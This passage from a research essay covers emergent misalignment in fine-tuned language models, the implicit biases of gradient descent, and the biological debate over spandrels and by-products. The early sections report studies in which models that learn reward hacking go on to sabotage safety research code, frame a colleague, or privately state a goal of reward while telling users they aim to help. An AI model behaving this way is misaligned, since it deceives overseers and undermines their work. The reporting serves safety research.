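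Measurements on real models support this. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues compared general and narrow solutions on efficiency and stability, and found the general one much easier to reach. Efficiency is how far the loss falls for a given size of weight change, and stability is how well a solution survives small disturbances. Dubiński and colleagues cite the same work as showing that the narrow solution has its own direction in the activations. The network can therefore represent a narrow rule, although it doesn't learn one by default.

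Zhang and colleagues also tried to reach a less harmful solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, and no run had both a lower training loss and clearly better behaviour on other topics than another run. They tested only one model, one dataset and a handful of schedules, all with LoRA, so better solutions may exist that those schedules could not reach.

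### Rival explanations

The loss of earlier safety training may contribute to these changes, but it cannot fully explain them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that the model learns nothing new, and that harmful behaviour returns because narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". But Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which had no safety training to lose, and insecure code made it far more misaligned than secure code did. Wang and colleagues also found strong effects in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. The evidence for some erosion comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found a modest correlation, about 0.3 on their larger question sets, between the pretrained model's results on individual questions and those of the fine-tuned models.

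Another experiment used training answers that people had written on a chemistry forum, which rules out hidden signals from an AI author as the cause. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, as the persona account predicts. But the upvoted answers also caused some, so bad content did not cause all of the misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the persona account more directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. Fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers used the layer with the strongest relationship, which somewhat inflates this figure. When they instructed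 a model to be evil instead of fine-tuning it, distance made no difference to how harmful its answers were. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to an evil persona.

They also found that format mattered. Turning advice into code or code into advice, while keeping the content, cut misalignment by about half on average. In Olmo, training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice shifted the activations in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.77, but the cosine between the medical advice and insecure code directions was about zero. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

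These results are compatible with training strengthening several character features, mainly in contexts that resemble the training data. They are strong evidence against a single feature that every bad dataset turns on. Dubiński and colleagues found a clear case of context dependence when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o behaved well on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them as Python strings. Training on the ordinary conversations penalized harmful answers in ordinary contexts, and the model learned to limit its broad misalignment to contexts that resembled code.

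This weakens some reassuring findings. Wang and colleagues reported that insecure code had to make up about 75% of a dataset before misalignment appeared, and that 35 training steps on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%. Their tests did not include prompts that resembled the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced emergent misalignment in a Qwen model, and at first found that it disappeared after only 40 good examples. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery vanished when the researchers made the lengths similar.

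The measurements are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that rates change substantially when a different model judges the same outputs or when researchers move the threshold. It describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested. Several teams have found the effect in many models, so its existence is well supported, but comparisons of exact percentages between studies mean little.

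### The same reward with a different instruction

In the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately trained models on bad answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that flawed rewards could have the same effect. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For instance, a model can write a program that exits before its tests run, so none of them fails.

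*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model first learned about possible hacks, either from its prompt or from synthetic documents added to its training text. It then practised on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were open to those hacks. Once models had learned to cheat, they also misbehaved on unrelated tests. In Qureshi's interview, Evans says that a model wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was reward, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful. When the researchers had a model work on a real safety research codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

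The Anthropic team then changed the training instruction to present reward hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to hack, but Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%, even though the tests did not include the instruction. The tasks, the reward and the kind of cheating were the same, so a developer who looked only at the rewarded behaviour could not have told which models had become broadly misaligned.

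The explanation is the same as for insecure code written on request. If the instructions forbid cheating, a model that cheats behaves like a character who breaks rules. If they allow it, a cooperative assistant could also cheat, so gradient steps that reinforce the cheating are less likely to strengthen a malicious character.

Attempts to reproduce these results have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained open models of four sizes, from 7 to 120 billion weights. The models learned to cheat in most runs, but misalignment was inconsistent. In one run, a small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, while the largest model changed little when it learned of the hacks from its prompt. Inoculation showed no benefit in these models. Average misalignment was highest with a prompt that asked for hacking, though Golechha and colleagues agreed in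 a discussion of the results that the low rates and wide error bars make this hard to interpret.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both halves of the Anthropic result in Llama-3.3-70B. The study used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail and a cheating one could pass. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. Models trained with an instruction saying that reward hacking was acceptable also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. The instruction's effect has therefore been replicated in at least one independent setting, but it may not hold for every model or training method.

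Inoculation can also leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer incorrectly. When they tested it with the same instruction, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. Afterwards, even harmless instructions, such as one to be truth-seeking, set off misaligned answers. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how much misalignment the Anthropic method leaves.

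Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the inoculating idea before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behaviour. The model then gave favourable answers about reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, because training on the documents alone had raised one of the misalignment measures.

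In a companion experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics did work as intended. Models that read them and then learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that this worked because the original model did not strongly associate reward hacking with consequentialism, whereas pretraining had already tied cheating to bad character. The documents in the main experiment changed what the model said about cheating, but the older association remained and still influenced what the model learned from the reward.

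## What settles a network's inner structure when the loss does not?

In the reward hacking experiments, what a model learned from a reward depended partly on associations it already had. Silent properties, which don't affect any output, depend even more directly on a network's history. Fitting the data cannot determine these properties, so the main candidates for what does are the starting weights, the step size, noise in the data and any penalty on the weights. A network with two weights is small enough that we can work out each effect exactly.

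### A network with two weights

The network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and the result by a weight $b$, so its output is $abx$. The only training example has input 1 and correct answer 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

$$L = \tfrac12 (ab - 1)^2$$

All pairs of weights with $ab = 1$ compute the same function and have zero loss. They differ in the balance between the two layers, measured here by $a^2 - b^2$, which can take any value.

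Write $r$ for the error, $ab - 1$. The gradient of the loss is $(rb, ra)$ and the gradient of the balance is $(2a, -2b)$. Their inner product is $2rab - 2rab$, which is zero, so by the first-order formula a very small step leaves the balance unchanged. Gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, conserves it exactly. The starting weights then determine where training ends:

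| Start $(a, b)$ | End $(a, b)$ | $a^2 - b^2$ | $a^2 + b^2$ at the end | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2.058, 0.486) | 4 | 4.47 | $x$ |
| (0.5, 0) | (1.064, 0.940) | 0.25 | 2.02 | $x$ |

The two trained networks give the same output for every input, but the first network does most of its computation in its first layer, while the second spreads it almost evenly across its layers.

A silent property can still change during training. The weight $a$ is also silent, because any nonzero $a$ gives the right output if $b = 1/a$. But its overlap with the loss is $rb$, which is nonzero as soon as $b$ is, and in the second run $a$ rises from 0.5 to 1.064. The balance differs from $a$ because its gradient points exactly in the direction that raises $a$ and lowers $b$ without changing the output, and the gradient of the loss has no component in that direction. The gradient of $a$ points only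 partly that way, so training can move $a$.

### Conserved balances in larger networks

Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that the same thing happens in much larger networks. In fully connected networks with linear or ReLU units, the sum of each hidden unit's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant under gradient flow, whatever the data.

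To prove that gradient descent works on certain two-layer problems, theorists had added a penalty to the loss that kept the layers at similar sizes. Du and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did about as well without it. Conservation explained this puzzling result. Developers normally start from small random weights, so all the differences start small and stay small.

A balanced network can also have the smallest weights of any network that computes the same function. Among pairs with $ab = 1$, the sum $a^2 + b^2$ is lowest, at 2, when the weights are equal. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that being balanced and having minimum size are equivalent for a family of models that represent large tables of numbers. It also shows that gradient flow starting from a balanced point stays at minimum size. The choice of starting weights can therefore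 have the same effect as adding a penalty on weight size to the loss.

Implicit bias can also select between networks that behave differently. Consider a linear classifier whose training examples can be separated by a straight boundary. The usual loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so they never settle at finite values. In 2018, Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that under gradient descent the direction of the weights does settle, giving the boundary with the maximum margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples. Two boundaries can classify every training example correctly and still classify new ones differently, so the position of the boundary is an untested property.

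### Finite steps and noisy labels

Real training takes finite steps. One step of size $\eta$ changes $a$ to $a - \eta r b$ and $b$ to $b - \eta r a$. Squaring and subtracting gives an exact result:

$$a^2 - b^2 \;\to\; (1 - \eta^2 r^2)\,(a^2 - b^2)$$

If training starts at (2, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first error is −1 and the first step multiplies the balance by 0.99. Later steps shrink the balance less because the error is smaller, and it ends at about 3.94 instead of 4. With a step size of 0.01, it ends at about 3.995.

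Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the conservation laws. *Are GATs Out of Balance?* (2023), which studies networks for data made of linked items, finds that the balance holds well enough at ordinary learning rates. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) say that results relying on conservation are questionable outside the toy case of infinitely small steps. The two-weight network suggests that both can be right. A drift of 1.5% hardly matters, but it could grow if the data are noisy.

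Suppose the correct answer in the training data is sometimes 0.5 and sometimes 1.5, at random. The best output is still 1, but even then the error on each example is about 0.5. Each step of size 0.1 then multiplies the balance by about 0.9975, so the balance halves every few hundred steps. Positive and negative errors both shrink it, because the formula contains only the square of the error. The balance keeps shrinking after the average loss has stopped falling.

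Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, observed this drift in almost the same network, trained on one noisy example at a time. The weights quickly reached the curve of solutions, where gradient flow would have stopped. They then moved slowly along it until both were close to 1 or both were close to −1, depending on where they started.

An approximation that David Barrett and Benoit Dherin published in 2021 helps to explain this, and researchers call the effect implicit gradient regularisation. They showed that gradient descent with small but finite steps roughly follows gradient flow on a slightly different loss:

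$$L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$$

The extra term penalises steep gradients. In the two-weight network it equals $\tfrac{\eta}{4} r^2 (a^2 + b^2)$, and to leading order it shrinks the balance by the same amount as the exact formula. With a single clean example, the term is zero at every solution. With noisy examples, the squared gradient averaged over batches stays above zero at a solution and varies along the curve, and it is lowest where the weights are balanced.

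Arditi and colleagues then tested what this predicts in larger networks. The task was to copy 16 numbers from input to output, with noise in the labels. Each of the two layers added its result to its input, so a network whose weights were all zero would already copy perfectly. Training generally didn't reach that solution. When the noise was uneven, the first layer stretched each direction by the fourth root of its noise variance, and the second layer undid the stretching. A direction with 16 times the noise variance of another was therefore stretched twice as much.

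The way a developer writes the network also matters. When Arditi and colleagues replaced each weight matrix with a product of two matrices, the loss and the functions the network could represent stayed the same, but the weights had different gradients. Training now drove the layers' own contributions to zero without any penalty on the weights.

Ziyin and colleagues prove more generally that the extra term removes nearly every continuous freedom that changes the overall size of the weights, such as scaling one layer up and the next one down. Freedoms that preserve that size can remain, including swaps of hidden units and rotations of the hidden activations. The copying networks fit this pattern: noise fixed how far the first layer stretched each direction but not how the result was rotated. With an optimizer like Adam, the rotations are generally no longer free either.

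### Weight decay

Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, also changes the balance. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$, the balance shrinks exponentially at a rate of $2\lambda$ under gradient flow, whatever the error. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the balance halves about every 350 steps of size 0.1. The weights end up equal, with a product of 0.99 instead of 1, because the smaller product reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error.

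Noise and weight decay both lead to equal weights in this small network, but their effects generally differ. Ziyin and colleagues show that weight decay tends to equalise the sizes of the layers' weights, whereas noise and finite steps tend to equalise the sizes of their gradients. When both are present, the result lies in between. In the copying task, for example, weight decay pulled the stretch factors towards 1, their value in the zero-weight solution, but the theory predicts that with uneven noise no finite penalty brings them exactly to 1.

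### Curvature limits where training can settle

The step size also rules out some solutions. Curvature measures how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. At a solution of the two-weight network, the curvature is zero along the curve of solutions and $a^2 + b^2$ across it. Near a solution, each step multiplies the error by about $1 - \eta(a^2 + b^2)$.

With a step size of 0.5, this factor is −1.24 at the first solution in the table, so the error changes sign and grows by 24% at every step. At the second solution the factor is about −0.01, so the error shrinks by about 99% at every step. In general, training can settle only where the curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is 4 here. The first solution's curvature of 4.47 is above this limit, and the second's curvature of 2.02 is below it.

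A run from (2, 0) with steps of 0.5 must therefore end somewhere else. The errors at the first three steps are −1, 1 and −1, so the loss doesn't fall, but each of these steps cuts the balance by a quarter, from 4 to 3, then 2.25, then 1.69. By then the curvature is low enough for the error to shrink to zero, and training ends near (1.465, 0.683). *Rod Flow* (2026) shows the same behaviour in another loss that depends on the product of two weights. Gradient flow settles at a minimum however sharp it is, while gradient descent bounces until the curvature has fallen to $2/\eta$.

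In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that ordinary neural networks spend much of their training near this limit, which they called the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes an image model trained with a step size of 0.01. The largest curvature of its loss rose to the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to swing back and forth in the most curved direction, and the loss went up. But the curvature soon dropped below the limit, the swings died down, and the cycle repeated. Over the long run the loss kept falling.

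The swings cause the drop in curvature. When the weights bounce between the two walls of a valley, at a distance $x$ from its floor, the slopes of the walls roughly cancel over two steps. This leaves the gradient along the floor plus $\tfrac12 x^2$ times the gradient of the curvature, so wide swings push the weights towards flatter parts of the valley. The two-weight network's curvature ended well below its limit because nothing pushed it back up. In real networks the curvature tends to rise during training, and Cohen and colleagues say there is no theoretical explanation for this yet.

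They also derived an equation for the average path through these swings, called the central flow. It follows the gradient of the loss but keeps the curvature from rising above $2/\eta$. In their experiments, it predicted the long-term path of several kinds of network with good accuracy. Barrett and Dherin's correction improved slightly on gradient flow while training was stable, but it failed at the edge of stability, where most of the discrepancy between gradient flow and gradient descent arises. The small-step theory behind the copying results therefore may not extend to networks trained with large steps.

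The derivation of the central flow was informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) gives conditions under which the flow emerges as a limit. Berthier writes the loss as a steep valley plus a weak slope along its floor. If the slope is 10,000 times weaker than the walls, the weights oscillate at every step, the curvature rises and falls over roughly 100 steps, and the weights move along the floor over roughly 10,000. He describes his results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence, and notes that the prediction fails in some artificial examples. *Edge Flow* (2026) models the rise and fall of the curvature as well as the average path. In a convolutional network, its path and the central flow both stayed close to the path of gradient descent, but were even closer to each other.

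### Degeneracy and unused parameters

The curve of solutions in the two-weight network is a simple case of degeneracy, where many settings of the weights implement the same function. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example from transformers. Part of each attention head consists of two matrices that affect the output only through their product, so infinitely many pairs of matrices produce the same output.

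An effective parameter count measures degeneracy by how fast the region of nearly perfect weights shrinks as the definition of "nearly perfect" tightens. If both weights mattered separately, requiring a loss 100 times lower would shrink the region's area by a factor of 100. Around a stretch of the curve $ab = 1$, the region is a strip, and its area shrinks only by a factor of 10. The network's effective parameter count is therefore one, although it has two weights.

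Degeneracy matters for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights and activations. For example, two hidden units might have equal activations on every training input. If their outgoing weights are 3 and 5, changing them to 8 and 0 leaves every training output the same. A researcher looking only at the weights could conclude that the second unit matters in one network and not in the other, although both networks produce the same outputs on the training data. If the units' activations differ on some input outside the training data, the way the weight is divided between them affects the output there and is an untested property.

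Bushnaq and colleagues identify other sources of such freedom, including ReLUs that switch on for exactly the same inputs, and propose a way of describing networks that removes some of this freedom. They also draw on singular learning theory, which predicts that learning favours more degenerate solutions because these take up more of the space of possible weights. The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which every possible setting of the weights counts more the better it fits the data. Gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point, so the prediction may not hold exactly for it.

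Some directions in weight space that look unused still lower the loss. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained small networks on regression problems and found that many runs ended in long, almost level channels. In these channels, two hidden units had nearly identical incoming weights and very large outgoing weights of opposite sign. The small difference between the units, multiplied by the large outgoing weights, computed a new function that neither unit could produce alone, so the units were not redundant even though they looked like copies. The loss was still falling, but so slowly that a researcher could easily have mistaken the channel for an ordinary flat minimum.

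### When function and representation come apart

Braun and colleagues, who arranged a network's hidden activations into the outline of an elephant, also asked what makes activations reflect the task. They used a task with items arranged in a hierarchy. In a network with small weights, items close in the hierarchy had similar activations. Other networks solved the same task, but the similarities between their activations had little to do with the hierarchy.

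A network doesn't need the orderly version to do well on new data. Braun and colleagues proved that two-layer linear networks with the lowest possible error on a second dataset can still have almost arbitrary hidden activations. Robustness to input noise doesn't require the orderly version either. In the two-weight network, noise in the input is multiplied by $ab$, so it changes the output by the same amount for any $a$ and $b$ with the same product.

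Noise in the weights does distinguish between solutions. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to both weights, the expected loss is about 0.022 for the first solution in the table and 0.010 for the second. The expected loss depends on $a^2 + b^2$, which weight decay also penalises and which sets the curvature. In the larger linear networks, Braun and colleagues showed that requiring robustness to weight noise fixes the similarities between hidden activations and leaves only rotations and reflections free. Requiring the smallest possible weights also fixes these similarities, though not always to the same values.

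They found similar behaviour in ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. Training from small random weights produced hidden activations that grouped the images by digit. The researchers then rearranged the activations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. In a stricter test, they rewrote trained networks in ways that preserved every output exactly, for example by duplicating units or adding units that had no effect. The rewritten networks had the same error on new images as the originals, but when noise was added to the weights, several of them deteriorated faster.

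So an orderly representation can come from small starting weights, weight decay or some other pressure towards robust weights, even when the task doesn't require one. The proofs describe which solutions exist and make no assumption about the training method, so they don't show which of these pressures acts in a given network. The results also affect how researchers should compare networks. In the linear simulations, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended more on which kind of solution each had than on whether they computed the same function.

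### Two ways to draw a skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Running a network on every position produces the whole picture and covers every input it will ever receive. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at each position likewise produces a picture for that unit.

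The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but new random weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

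The networks differ internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the mouth and eyes. The trained network's units show irregular patches, and the two sides of the picture match only at the final layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or close an eye, while changing one in the trained network distorts the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation unified and factored, and the trained network's fractured and entangled.

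Rotating the hidden activations could make a tidy representation look messy, so the comparison might depend on the choice of units. Kumar and colleagues checked this by viewing the activations along other axes and changing the weights in random directions, and the contrast remained. They chose which weight changes to show in the paper but published the full set. They also found the same pattern in two other pictures.

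The cause is less certain. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later changes could build on that symmetry, whereas the other network was trained directly on the finished picture. But the evolved network also began small and grew, and people chose its picture from thousands. An experiment from 2011 suggests that aiming at a fixed target contributes to the disorder. Researchers used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to evolve networks directly toward Picbreeder images, and the resulting networks were larger than the originals. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds that the unified kind is rare among all the solutions to a problem. Rarity would fully explain the disorder only if training picked solutions at random, which it does not.

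A network's inner organisation can affect what it learns next even when it doesn't affect its present outputs. Suppose the correct answer for the two-weight network changes from 1 to 2. After one step of size 0.1, the first network in the table outputs 1.46 and the second outputs 1.21, although they agreed on every input before the step. Kumar and colleagues argue similarly that, of the two skull networks, the one that represents symmetry once can change both sides of a face together, while the other has to change each side separately.

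Gradient descent can produce more regular networks if the loss includes a term that rewards regularity. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first network's activations and penalised the first when the compression failed. In a network that drew a butterfly, the hidden activations then followed the picture's structure more closely, while the picture stayed nearly the same.

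They also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. Such networks often memorise the training problems first and solve new ones only much later, a delay called grokking. With weight decay alone, one run memorised its problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve the rest. Adding the new penalty cut the median number of steps by a factor of about 12, not counting the training of the second network. In this task the inner structure affected the answers to problems outside the training set, so it did show up in the loss on those problems.

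### Objections to generalising from small networks

Most exact results in this area concern networks that have no practical use. Arditi and colleagues kept the step size constant, drew fresh data at every step and left out momentum and adaptive optimizers. Even so, the predictions were wrong in some cases where the inputs and the noise were uneven in different directions. They say nobody yet understands when the theory predicts correctly. The central flow describes realistic networks, but only when every step uses the whole training set, which is rare in practice. The small models are good evidence that step size, noise and starting weights affect inner structure, but we can't infer from them how large these effects are in a language model.

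The inner structure of large networks may also vary less in practice than the mathematics allows. Separately trained models often develop similar representations, and Ziyin and colleagues argue that the pressure from noise and finite steps helps explain why. If so, the starting point may matter less in large models than it does with two weights.

More varied training data could have a similar effect. A network that draws one skull can store its two sides separately with little disadvantage, but one that draws thousands would benefit from representing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open. They also call the comparison between their networks and language models imperfect.

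Their evidence from language models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 every time when the objects were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that it used different mechanisms for the two sums. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. It may have learned a single way of adding, or enough separate ones to cover both cases, and its answers to these questions would be the same either way.

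Finally, the balance between two layers doesn't affect the loss on any example, whereas a disposition to lie when unobserved is missing from the loss only because the current training examples don't test for it. Additional examples could therefore act on that disposition.

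## What does the dispute over spandrels in biology teach about by-products?

A by-product is a property that training produced but that did not help lower the loss. By-products can be orderly, which makes it easy to invent a purpose for them. Evolutionary biologists have argued about a similar problem since 1979, when Gould and Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* attacked the habit of explaining every feature of an organism by its use.

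### The argument from San Marco

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on four rounded arches. Where two neighbouring arches meet below the dome, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. A dome on four arches leaves four such spaces whether or not anyone decorates them. In St Mark's, each one contains a mosaic. An evangelist sits in the wide upper part, and below him, where the space narrows, a man representing a biblical river pours water from a pitcher. The design fits the space so well that a visitor might think the builders made the triangles to hold it.

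Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often made the visitor's mistake. Researchers would divide an organism into traits and explain each as the best design for some use. If a trait looked imperfect, they called it a compromise with other needs. Gould and Lewontin agreed that natural selection is the most important cause of evolution. But they objected that when one story about a trait's use failed, researchers replaced it with another and seldom asked whether the trait had evolved for any use.

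Gould and Lewontin discuss a study in which David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy and their mates the first time, but much less the later times. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity when it could still cost them offspring. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have recognised the dummy. Barash could have checked this by showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid. Another team repeated the study with a related species and found no attacks on mates. They suggested that replacement mates were scarcer in that species, which would make both results fit the theory.

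Gould and Lewontin list five alternatives to the claim that selection built a trait for its present use. Most have a loose counterpart in training:

| Alternative | Example from biology | Loose counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Gene variants spread at random in small populations | Random starting weights |
| Correlation with a selected trait | Selecting mice for body size also changes their brains | Gradient overlap |
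| Good fit without selection, or selection without better fit | Corals grow into shapes that suit the current; a mutation for more eggs spreads though no more young survive | A prompt improves answers without changing weights; cheating raises the reward |
| Several equally good solutions | Land snails on windy coasts develop thick white shells in different ways | Networks with the same loss |
| A later use for an existing part | Mosaics on spandrels | Fine-tuning that relies on a by-product of pretraining |

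### Were the spandrels by-products?

The example itself was contentious. Architects use "spandrel" for the flat triangle beside an arch in a rectangular frame and "pendentive" for the curved triangle under a dome, so *The spandrels of San Marco* had the wrong title. *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)* explains that flat spandrels have no important structural purpose, but pendentives carry the dome's weight to the columns. Heavy masonry behind the pendentives also stops the dome from pushing the columns outwards.

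The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *One Fan's Pratfalls* (1996) that the example fails on either reading of the word "spandrel". If a spandrel is a pendentive, the builders had other options and chose a good one, so it is a clear case of design. If a spandrel is whatever fills the gap between arch and dome, it is inevitable, but only because something has to go there. Choosing what to put there is then a design problem, and in biology natural selection solves such problems. Dennett had at first thought the pendentives were chosen for their looks, but he accepted a correction from Robert Mark, a historian of engineering, that they also served a structural purpose. The alternatives he had proposed, such as small arches across the corners, would have worked only for much smaller domes.

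Gould replied in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (1997) that the by-products were the number of the pendentives and their roughly triangular shape. Both follow from putting a round dome on four arches, whatever load the masonry carries. This is a good answer, but it narrows the claim. The same masonry has some properties that the builders needed and others that came with them, so we have to ask whether a particular property is a by-product. The same is true of the two-weight network, where the product of the weights lowers the loss, while the balance between them depends on where training started.

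Biologists also defended adaptive stories as a research method. Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, calls them hypotheses, which scientists can propose quickly but need time to test. He concedes that some researchers had proposed them without much evidence, but notes that many papers citing Gould and Lewontin consider their alternatives to adaptation, explain why none fits, and settle on an adaptive explanation. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* (2016) recommends starting from the hypothesis that a trait is neutral. Machine learning researchers can easily test such a hypothesis by training a control, as they did in the subliminal learning experiments.

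### By-products that become useful

A young mammal's skull has gaps between bones that have not yet fused, and these gaps help the head pass through the birth canal. Darwin noted that young birds and reptiles have the same gaps, though they only have to break out of an egg. He inferred that the gaps came from the way skulls grow and that mammals later benefited from them.

Biologists disagreed about whether to call a feature an adaptation if it is useful now but arose for another reason. *Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) proposed calling such a feature an exaptation and keeping "adaptation" for features that selection built for their current role. An exaptation may have begun as a by-product or as an adaptation for something else.

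Gould and Vrba's main example is a common account of how birds evolved. Feathers first provided insulation, larger feathers on the arms then helped to catch insects, and flight came last. The black heron now also spreads its wings over shallow water to make a shadow in which it can see fish. Its wings are an exaptation for fishing, but the posture is an adaptation, since selection modified the bird's behaviour for fishing. Gould and Vrba wrote that a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that feathers came before flight. Since 1996, palaeontologists have found many feathered dinosaurs that could not fly, though these are relatives of birds rather than proven ancestors.

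We can't tell why a feature arose from its present use, and a feature that arose by accident can still be important. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould gives the example of the human brain, which can do thousands of things unrelated to the reasons it became large.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) suggests that a new use becomes a new function when the thing is modified to serve that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds. WD-40 began as a way to displace water, and many people now use it as a lubricant. Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still a water displacer, because there is little evidence that its makers have changed the formula to lubricate better. The paper argues that fine-tuning gives language models new functions, as the added colours did for Play-Doh. Applied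 to a single feature, the same standard implies that a by-product of pretraining gains a function if later training adjusts it for a new task, but not merely because a researcher finds a use for it.

### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a useful pair of terms in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection* and illustrated them with his son's toy (quoted in the blog Hodges' Model, 2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of perforated discs, with smaller holes in each lower disc. When a child shakes the toy, each ball falls until it reaches holes that are too small for it, so the smallest balls end up at the bottom.

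Balls of each size also have their own colour, and the smallest are green. Shaking the toy therefore collects green balls at the bottom, but they get there because they are small. Sober calls this selection *for* small size and selection *of* green balls. "Selection for" describes what caused the success, and "selection of" covers everything that came along with it.

The distinction holds even if two traits always occur together. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that there cannot then be selection for one and not the other, but Sober (2010) rejects this in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. The toy supports him, because its holes sort balls by size whatever their colour. Even if every small ball is green, a small red ball would fall to the bottom and a large green one would not.

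The two kinds of selection are easy to confuse when a by-product is a good predictor. The sound of a heartbeat has intricate structure and reveals how hard the heart is working, but it does not help pump blood. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023) warns that patterns in brain recordings can be similarly misleading about function.

What training selects for may also differ from what the developer wants. If every training photograph of a cow includes grass, a grass detector can lower the loss just as a cow detector can. Training selects for both, although the developer wanted only the cow detector. The correlation in the toy is different because colour has no effect on where a ball lands.

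### An equation for correlated change

In mice, selection for body size alone also enlarges the brain, by about 3% for each 10% increase in body size on the figures that Gould and Lewontin cite. Russell Lande published an equation for such effects in 1979:

$$\Delta z = G\beta$$

Here $\Delta z$ lists the changes in a population's average traits over one generation. The list $\beta$ gives the strength of selection on each trait, which is the rate at which the logarithm of average fitness rises with that trait when the others stay fixed. The diagonal entries of the table $G$ give the heritable variation in each trait, and the other entries are covariances, which measure how strongly two traits tend to be inherited together.

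González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, illustrate the equation with a $G$ that has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. If selection acts only on the first trait, with $\beta = (0.2, 0)$, then

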